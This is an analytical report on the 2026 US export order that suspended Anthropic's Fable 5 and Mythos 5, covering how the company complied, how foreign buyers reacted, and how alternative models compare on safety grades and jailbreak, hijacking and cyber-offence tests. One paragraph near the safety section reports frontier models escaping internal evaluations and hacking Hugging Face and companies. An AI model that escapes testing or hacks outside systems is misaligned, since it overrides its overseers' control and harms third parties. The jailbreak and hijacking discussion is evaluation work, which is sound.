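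Semafor's source may have been describing a garbled version of the same episode, though nobody has shown this. Doubts about Anthropic's partners would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had few of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed, and only selected organisations could use it, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5. The government's first concession, a list of approved American organisations, is also consistent with concern about who the partners were. But the two products share an underlying model, and officials may have named both as a precaution.

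Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. His testimony doesn't settle why the government issued the order. Some critics suspected that it was part of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and Pete Hegseth did celebrate the order. Sacks denied any connection, and a government that wanted to punish Anthropic would probably not have lifted the order so soon.

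### The government's case for acting first

Officials had decent reasons to act before they were sure. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was safe only if its safeguards worked. The warning came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is highly critical of the order, notes in his newsletter thezvi that Britain's AI Security Institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak of Fable 5 before launch. The institute had also reported progress towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though according to Anthropic no tester had found one.

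Waiting could also have done harm. A company can switch off a closed model, but an attacker who has already used it to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software keeps that knowledge. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative move, since the government can judge the technical merits afterwards. An official told Axios on 12 June that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. There is some support for that reason, as HSF Kramer cites an Associated Press report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems.

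Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, finds that the two sides disagree mainly over whether a government should restrict a model for what it adds to the tools attackers already have, or for having a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic relied on the first approach, since attackers who can get the same result from GPT-5.5 lose little without Fable 5. Hoefer thinks the second is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because nobody can withdraw a capability once it has spread. But if having the capability were enough, the government should have restricted GPT-5.5 as well.

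An official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar set by Mythos. That position is consistent if officials took Amazon's finding as a sign that the safeguards were weaker than they had thought, and that a later technique might expose abilities only Mythos had, even if they did not believe this technique was dangerous in itself.

These arguments support a short pause for everybody better than a ban by nationality. As written, the export order barred a British bank from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. Officials used a law aimed at foreigners because an executive order that relied on voluntary participation gave them no power to stop a launch. Days before the export order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a dangerous model on the basis of outside assessments, with protections against arbitrary decisions. Congress had not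 passed such a law.

### Was the worldwide shutdown overcompliance?

American citizens and permanent residents lost access to a model that the order allowed them to use, which literally fits the definition of overcompliance. But unlike a bank that drops a charity, Anthropic had no quick way to check which users were eligible on the evening of 12 June.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking foreign internet addresses. As a hypothetical example, suppose 500,000 foreign nationals in the country had tried to use Fable 5 and Anthropic had improvised a nationality check that was right 99% of the time. About 5,000 would have got through, and each might have counted as an unlicensed export. Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, so even a fairly good filter would have been a legal risk.

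Anthropic therefore seems to have been forced to cut off everybody on the first night, though this is less clear two weeks later. By then it might have been able to build a service for customers such as American agencies that employ only citizens, although there is no sign that it tried. HSF Kramer noticed that the company changed its privacy policy during this period to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users this way by the time of another such order, cutting off everybody would be a choice.

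In other respects Anthropic didn't pull back out of fear, as some banks do under sanctions. It kept selling all its other models, including Opus 4.8, the most capable one still available, and it brought Fable 5 back within a day of the order's end. The main exception was Mythos 5. The third letter removed the licence requirement worldwide, but Anthropic still gave the model only to the approved American organisations while it discussed access for its other partners, including foreign ones, with the government. No written rule required this. Since the company had its own safety reasons for restricting Mythos 5 and had just promised to cooperate, it was probably acting more to stay on good terms with the government than out of confusion about the law.

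| Who was affected | What they lost | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers | Fable 5, until 1 July | The order required it |
| Americans and permanent residents | Fable 5, until 1 July | Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners |
| Foreign partners in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5, beyond 30 June | Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government |
| Programmers with harmless requests | Some answers from Fable 5, from 1 July | Anthropic added a stricter filter to end the dispute |

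It's also possible that officials wanted everyone to lose access. They had first asked Anthropic to take the models down, and the order had that effect. If they foresaw this, the restrictions beyond what the order required served the government's purpose, much as a bank's refusal of lawful Russian business may serve the purpose of sanctions. The letter's wording doesn't show whether officials intended this, and none seem to have complained that Anthropic went too far.

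### The stricter filter

Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier raises a false alarm, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Anthropic hasn't published the rate of false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests use the reported technique, and that the new filter raises the share of harmless requests diverted from 1% to 2%. It would stop 99 of the 100 and divert about 10,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each request it was meant to catch. That could be worthwhile if each of the 99 might lead to a serious attack. But Anthropic says the technique only reached work that the original filter had blocked as an extra precaution. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, which now receives the diverted requests, could find the same flaws.

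The filter resembles overcompliance by banks more than the shutdown does. Sacks had said that the administration wanted the jailbreak fixed, but nobody had told Anthropic in writing how resistant to jailbreaks Fable 5 had to be, and the members of Congress were still asking what criteria would end the order. A company in that position can't know how much caution is enough, so it has reason to add more than it considers necessary. But before any official complained, Anthropic had made its safety margin larger than in any earlier launch. Its users therefore face two layers of caution, one that the company chose and one that it added as a concession to the government, and a programmer whose request is diverted can't tell which is responsible.

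### GPT-5.6, limited before anyone relied on it

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would release its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. It had shown the government the models' abilities beforehand, and the administration had asked for the limited release. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government approved the partners. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and expected to make the models more widely available within weeks.

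The timing of the restrictions made a large difference to customers. Someone who had moved a hospital booking system to Fable 5 on 10 June could use it for two days before an interruption of unknown length. A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 kept using GPT-5.5 and lost only the improvement. In the earlier buyer model, the $20m loss from a cutoff arises only after a company has built on a product, so a limit before release costs far less even if it lasts as long. Foreign companies still had a reason to worry, because a government that chooses the first customers can give its own country's companies access first.

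OpenAI's decision may also be a purer example of a company doing more than the law requires. It had agreed to a request under a nominally voluntary executive order, and there was no public sign that it had received a letter like Anthropic's. But it had just watched a rival lose its best product in an evening. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not cross the White House. Kessler came close to agreeing in July, when he told the House committee that developers who ignore the voluntary route now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal". OpenAI's caution comes from fear of what officials might do next, since it presumably understood what they were asking.

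OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the risk analysis firm RANE that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". The administration could reply that the process worked better than the one it had used on Anthropic, because officials raised their concerns before release. But Anthropic had also shown its model to the government before launch, and that did not protect its customers three days later.

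## What foreign buyers did after the June 2026 order

Foreign politicians reacted to the June order within a day. Foreign customers' reactions are harder to see because few companies announce which AI models they pay for. A cancelled contract is much better evidence than a politician's warning about dependence, because replacing a supplier takes money and staff time, while giving a speech takes almost no effort. There is plenty of evidence that buyers turned away from American AI after June, but very little of it is strong.

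### What leaders said

Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported the first European complaints the day after the order, and Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes several of them. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, wanted Europe to build its own language models and open-weight models. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but added, "We will have done something wrong if we just accept this".

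Most of these people probably held the same views before June, though the order gave them a new argument. Grudler said that the order demonstrated what the party had "warned about so many times". *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, calling it "another wake-up call". France's advisory council on AI and digital policy also called for a response, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026).

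In private, the leaders often asked for more American AI. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in Évian, five days after the order, they discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that would let their countries get around the block. Governments would have had no reason to negotiate for Anthropic's models if they had decided to do without them.

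It also isn't clear how much the shutdown hurt anyone abroad. Tom's Hardware wrote that the shutdown had halted government and private projects all over the world. In *Total Recall*, the research company Forrester thought it unlikely that companies had suffered much, because most had not yet built anything important on a three-day-old model. Forrester is probably right about Fable 5, but the organisations that had been using Mythos for defensive security work had more to lose.

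Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, compares the order to Edward Snowden's leaks that year about how the National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies. After the leaks, Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for a "European internet", and customers looked for European suppliers. The distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. But the EU still depends on foreign providers for more than 80% of its key digital products and services, according to an EU estimate quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. The Snowden case suggests that foreigners can keep buying American technology for more than a decade while distrusting it.

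### Announced plans and sales pitches

Kerry counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. Governments take years to plan and fund such projects, so nearly all must have begun before June. The order may speed them up. Kerry argues only that it strengthens an existing ambition.

Some sellers responded much faster. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as available across borders. On 14 June the city of Rio de Janeiro released an open model that it had adapted from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI lab, promoted its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of these moves was a coincidence.

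That can be only partly true. The order could have changed the release date and the advertising, but Z.ai and Rio must have started work on their models long before it. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, build on Qwen. Both choices date from 2025, before anyone had restricted an AI model by nationality. Governments were already moving towards Chinese open-weight models before the order, presumably because the models were free and good.

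The sales pitches show what sellers thought their customers feared, but Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures for how many customers the sellers won. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". This advice suited Palantir's business, because it sells software that works with other companies' models.

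### What governments bought

France made the clearest purchasing decision. It announced that it would replace Palantir's data-analysis software with a French product and cited the Anthropic cutoff, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware. French officials had wanted a domestic replacement for years, so the order probably settled the timing or gave them a good public reason. Palantir had nothing to do with the order, so the decision is evidence that the order damaged trust in American suppliers generally, as Kerry feared. But Palantir's product is not an AI model, so France did not give up a frontier model.

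While some European officials were warning against depending on American models, others spent the summer trying to get access to one. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The talks with Anthropic had lasted five months, so they began before the order and continued through it. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Testing a model does not mean relying on it every day, and ENISA had good reason to study the best hacking model, whoever made it.

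For Canada and Japan, the most prominent responses were Carney's advice to diversify and Sakana's advertisement, and neither is a purchase.

### What companies did

European companies were mostly unenthusiastic about buying local. While the two models were still off, when alarm should have been highest, Francesca Musiani, who studies digital sovereignty at the French research agency CNRS, told Raconteur that most European businesses were putting productivity and performance ahead of sovereignty. SAP, the German software company, wrote in June that "fully localized infrastructure may be neither feasible nor desirable".

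Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, saw exceptions among companies with valuable trade secrets. He thinks concern about protecting such secrets was probably a major reason why ASML, the Dutch maker of chip equipment, bought a stake in the French AI developer Mistral. Finance and energy companies also care more about sovereignty, partly because their regulators worry about relying on a few providers from one country. Raconteur's experts said companies worried about sovereignty might instead adopt no new technology at all, as the theory of waiting predicts.

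Several large European companies already used models from more than one country. Siemens uses China's DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models. Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Raconteur notes that this reduces their exposure to a cutoff, but does not say that either company did it because of the order. Both are far bigger than most buyers and can afford engineers to maintain several systems.

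There is better evidence from banks that the order itself mattered. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, in a trade journal on financial risk, reports that the restrictions were pushing foreign banks to add providers for fear of another sudden withdrawal. Some European regulators had also privately raised the issue of supplier concentration. The headline gives cost as a second motive, and the banks may not know how much each motive contributed.

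American companies were also looking for alternatives. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software company Corridor, told The Verge that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-US providers of open-weight models. He called the contracts backups, so the companies apparently planned to keep their main suppliers.

Forrester advised its clients to do much the same. It called the instinct to flee to a non-US provider "understandable and wrong", because European and Chinese models are subject to their own governments and export rules. It recommended using software that can send the same work to different models, and testing fallback models before clients need them. It also suggested looking at providers in other regions to supplement American ones.

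Some foreign buyers also moved work or spending away from Claude, but the best-documented cases have other causes. In August Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, said that a model it had built on Qwen would take over document-review work from Claude. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports its chief technology officer's argument that a specialised model can do the job at lower cost. Spellbook, a Canadian maker of contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a *Forbes* report cited in Sacra's market-research profile *Anthropic*. Both companies did roughly what Carney had recommended, one to save money and the other to stop funding a competitor, though only Thomson Reuters moved to a model that the US government can't switch off.

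### The OpenRouter figures

The most quoted evidence of an exodus from US models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many AI models through one account. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in its usage fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to *US Crackdown on Top AI Fuels Open-Source Surge*, an AFP report published by Asharq Al-Awsat. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

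The order came on 12 June, too late to explain most of the 22-point fall. If the share fell steadily, it lost about 4.4 points a month, so it would have lost fewer than three during the 18 days of the order. The loss of Fable 5 couldn't have made much direct difference either, since it had been on sale for only three days.

Price is the likelier cause. AFP itself attributes the growing popularity of open models to the rising cost of using closed ones. In August Z.ai said it would charge $0.50 for a million tokens (word fragments that models process) of output from its new GLM-5.3-Flash. The later Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 for the same amount. The two models differ in quality, but a developer with simple tasks may not need the better one.

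Cheap models also account for a larger share of tokens than of spending. If American models cost ten times as much per token as the others, a fall in their share of tokens from 55% to 33% would reduce their share of spending from 92% to 83%.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are developers who chose a service designed to make changing models easy, while large companies usually buy directly or through their cloud provider. Distribution partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), and none of that business would show up on OpenRouter. AFP's percentages also don't separate foreign developers from American ones.

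An American model was back near the top of the rankings by August, when GPT-5.6 Luna placed third by tokens in the week to the 18th. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was ninth. Sacra links Luna's position to OpenAI's price cuts. Luna belongs to the model family that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit in June, so developers who were supposedly avoiding political risk adopted it within weeks once it was cheap.

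### Spending by American companies

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses, publishes a monthly index of how many of its customers pay each AI provider. The figures below show this index alongside the other main measures.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's share of OpenRouter usage | 55% (January) | 33% (June) | Developers who use OpenRouter |
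| Businesses paying Anthropic | 41.0% (May) | 43.5% (July) | Ramp's customers, mostly American |
| Businesses paying OpenAI | 39.6% (May) | 39.7% (July) | Ramp's customers, mostly American |
| Businesses paying for platforms that offer open-weight models | 4.5% (January) | 6.1% (July) | Ramp's customers that buy AI |
| Anthropic's revenue | $11.6bn (second quarter) | $17.0bn (third quarter) | All its customers |

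Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, the month it switched off its best public model, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Nolan reports a further rise of 1.1 points in July. Platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models kept growing at about the same rate, gaining about 0.26 points a month from January to June and 0.3 points in July. Of the companies that paid for such a platform in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

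The index covers American companies, which Washington had not cut off by nationality. But they lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, so the index is some evidence that an 18-day interruption doesn't by itself drive customers away. That evidence may be weak, because most customers didn't need Fable 5. In July it made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

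The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the index counts which companies pay a provider, not how much they spend. A customer that moved 90% of its work elsewhere but kept one subscription would still count.

Some of the movement between providers also had causes that predated the order. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, based on April's figures, warned that Anthropic could lose customers because of its prices and frequent outages. Both are reasons to keep a second supplier even when government policy is stable. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Kharazian, reports that 16% of businesses were already paying both OpenAI and Anthropic in January, twice the share of a year earlier.

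That share has probably grown. In July, 43.5% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% paid for any AI product in September. If all three percentages describe the same group of businesses, and the share paying for any AI product was no higher in July than in September, at least 27% must have paid both companies. But using two American suppliers protects a foreign buyer only against an order aimed at one of them. In late June, OpenAI limited its new model at the government's request while Anthropic's was still switched off.

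Surveys can't yet show how foreign buyers responded to the order. The best-known one, by the consulting firm McKinsey, covers 97 countries, but Benaich notes that its fieldwork ran from 4 May to 8 June. It ended four days before the order, so it can serve only as a baseline for next year.

### Demand from July to November

Anthropic grew quickly after the order. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and $17.0 billion in the third, according to the company's amended filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Contracted revenue that it had not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September (Sacra), so customers as a whole were still making commitments.

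Revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. That is weak evidence that buyers left in large numbers, because growth of 144% a quarter could not have lasted long. Anthropic also estimates that its price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue.

Foreign revenue could easily have fallen without the worldwide total showing it. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney, and the share was probably similar in the spring. On that assumption, foreign customers paid about $3.9 billion in the second quarter and Americans about $7.7 billion. If foreign revenue had then halved, American revenue would have had to grow by 95% to produce the third-quarter total. That is fast growth, but total revenue had grown faster in the previous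 quarter. A fall of a few per cent in foreign revenue would not be noticeable in the total.

Usage and revenue are also spread very differently across countries. Malay Mail (2025) reported in September that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States. Businesses provide most of the revenue, so many foreign users could leave without much effect on it.

OpenAI's figures have similar limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active business user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's most advanced models and 1.4-fold for all its models. These averages include only active users. A company that cancelled in July would drop out of them, and if it had been a light user, its departure would raise the average.

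Spending on AI also grew across the wider market. Companies spent $177 billion on AI in 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the total doesn't show which suppliers gained from foreign customers. Growth among American businesses had slowed by the autumn. Their AI spending rose only 1.65% from September to October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), so weaker growth at Anthropic after June need not have come from foreign customers.

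In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the order among the government actions that could harm its relations with customers and warns that similar actions could happen again, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The Reuters report describes possible harm and doesn't mention customers who have already left.

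### Hedging or switching

This evidence fits hedging much better than switching. Foreign banks were adding providers, Stamos described backup contracts, and ENISA kept negotiating for Mythos. Nearly all of Ramp's businesses that paid for open-weight platforms also kept an American lab. The earlier buyer model predicted hedging for all but the most worried customers.

The order may also have raised buyers' estimates of the risk less than the headlines suggest. Access returned after 18 days, so a foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that Washington may cut it off without warning but will probably restore it within weeks. That buyer needs a temporary substitute, and the weaker Claude models, which stayed available throughout, would have been enough for much of the work.

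But hedging could gradually turn into switching. Thomson Reuters moved one kind of work, and a company could move another every few months without ever deciding to leave its main supplier. Each step would look like ordinary cost-cutting. If the backup supplier improves, it could be doing most of the work within a few years. The figures so far cover less than six months and can't rule out that buyers are doing this.

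Hedging may not be very thorough either. Forrester told companies to test their fallbacks, which suggests that most hadn't. Some companies that signed backup contracts in June probably haven't set up the backups, so they would still lose most of the work in a long cutoff.

### How to isolate the effect of the order

None of these measures separates the order's effect from the effects of other events in 2026, such as price cuts, outages and better Chinese models. A better test would compare foreign and American customers of the same provider before and after 12 June. Price cuts and new rivals affected both groups, so a difference between them that appeared in June would be evidence of the order's effect.

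Suppose Anthropic's American customers spent 50% more in the autumn than in the spring, while similar foreign customers spent 35% more. Dividing 1.35 by 1.50 gives 0.90, so the order would have cost Anthropic about 10% of its foreign revenue. The calculation assumes the two groups' spending would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Anthropic could check that assumption by comparing their spending growth from January to May and matching each foreign customer with an American one of similar size and industry.

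Comparing foreign buyers with American ones would measure only the additional effect of being foreign and of knowing that the government had aimed the order at foreigners. Americans also lost Fable 5, so any damage that the interruption did to both groups would cancel out. The comparison would therefore understate Anthropic's total loss, but it would be more useful for predicting how other countries will respond to further restrictions.

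Anthropic lost defence business in the United States from March onwards because of the Pentagon's ban on Claude. That would slow its American growth and make foreign customers look more loyal than they were, so the researchers should leave out defence contractors. They should also convert foreign contracts at constant exchange rates, because a weaker euro makes dollar prices harder for European customers to afford.

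Running the same comparison for Google's AI customers would help show what buyers feared, since the June order didn't cover Google's models. If foreign growth fell behind at Anthropic but not at Google, buyers were probably afraid of another order against Anthropic. If it fell behind at both, starting in June, they were probably afraid that the US government would restrict American AI companies more generally. The second result would be more worrying for American AI, because no single company could fix the problem.

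Most hedging would not show up in total spending, since a customer can sign a backup contract without spending less on Claude. Companies such as Pleo and Spendesk, which manage business expenses in Europe, have records like Ramp's. They could count how many customers of an American lab began paying a European or Chinese provider after June, and check whether the new payments stayed small.

A comparison of existing accounts misses companies that never opened one, so new customers need a separate count. Anthropic could compare new business accounts by country, but it would need help from Amazon and Google to count the customers who buy through them.

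Anthropic's first annual report should give a rough answer sooner. The company went public in November, and US accounting rules require listed companies to report American and foreign revenue separately each year, so the report should show whether the foreign share in 2026 was still about a third. Even a large fall would be ambiguous, because American demand may have grown faster. But if the share held steady or rose, it would be hard to believe that many foreign buyers had left.

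## How safe, and how dependable, are the models that buyers turn to

Most foreign buyers seem to have added a supplier after June instead of leaving the one they had. They could choose another American lab such as OpenAI or Google, the French developer Mistral, a national model, or a Chinese open-weight model, which they could run themselves or rent from a cloud company. In the best-known set of safety grades, Mistral has the lowest score and one American lab scores below two Chinese labs, although warnings that erratic controls will backfire are usually about the Chinese models.

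### Grades for nine developers

The grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about against fixed standards, weighing the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

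| Developer | Home | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
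| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Risk assessment covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check the results. Current harms covers the models' scores on public safety tests and matters such as user privacy and military work. A buyer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google moves to a developer that tests about as carefully. Mistral and all three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, so a buyer who moves to any of them moves to a less careful developer, at least on the published evidence.

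But the low grades partly reflect a lack of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute relies on what companies disclose and on a survey that only five of the nine answered, and it admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Its indicators include whether a company answered that survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. On current harms, where the models' behaviour counts for more, Z.ai and Alibaba are one step below OpenAI and ahead of Meta.

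The reviewers also thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected China's regulations, not the companies' own leadership on safety. Those regulations mainly cover services offered to the public in China, so a company in Munich that runs Z.ai's weights uses the model without Chinese regulators supervising it.

Mistral's F may matter less than it seems, because its models are weaker than the leaders'. Not testing for dangerous abilities does less harm if the models don't have them. The index includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, so a company can be graded without being among the leaders.

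Good grades don't guarantee safe behavior either. In July, after the institute finished collecting evidence, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

### Tests of the models themselves

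Some researchers test how models behave instead of grading the companies. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which follows families of models over a year, finds consistently low risk from GPT and Claude. Risk from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose early and then fell in several areas, while the risk of losing control of xAI's Grok rose sharply. These results match the index for the top-ranked companies and xAI, but are more favorable to the Chinese companies.

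The security company Gray Swan pays people to try to make models misbehave. Of the 24 models in the November contest on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. The model with the weakest safeguards in the contest was therefore American. If every attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would break Terra about 6% of the time and Nemotron about 91% of the time.

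Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's results when they worked as autonomous agents. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be better if other testers confirmed OpenAI's lead. But his position wouldn't explain why open models as a group did badly.

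### What government testers found in Kimi K3

The index doesn't grade Moonshot, so the best evidence on its models comes from government testers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

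One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must work through 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

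| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| V8 flaws turned into the most severe kind of attack | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network steps completed | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Full network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

The 76% comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network on average. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it had been built with a way through. K3 is therefore a danger to a small company with neglected systems, but the test is weak evidence of how it would do against a well-defended bank.

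K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of task. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, including the filters in the public versions, to measure the most those models could do. So the table compares roughly the version of K3 that a criminal could get with versions of the American models that a criminal mostly couldn't get.

A filter can matter a lot in a long attack. Suppose it has a separate 10% chance of catching each harmful step, and one block ends the attempt. A 32-step attack would get past it only about 3% of the time. A model that completed the network in 65% of attempts without the filter would complete it in about 2% with it, far below K3's one in ten. Real attackers would rephrase and try again, so 2% is too low, but the weaker model without a filter may still be more useful to many criminals.

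The evaluation was also limited because K3's hosting arrangements allowed the testers to run only some of their usual tests, and because they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.2 with the American filters on

Unlike the K3 evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from two weeks earlier, tested safeguards on the publicly available versions of the American models. The testers downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on their own cloud servers, as a foreign buyer might.

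GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

Ordinary buyers probably care most about hijacking, in which a malicious email or document gives instructions to an AI agent that reads it. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept improving the attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* draws a harsher conclusion from an evaluation of the same model, but that conclusion fits GLM-5.2's handling of misuse better than its resistance to hijacking.

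### How quickly the gap closes

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and its weights followed in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest one. So within five months of the order that barred foreigners from Mythos 5, anyone with enough chips could download and run a model about as good at attacking these networks.

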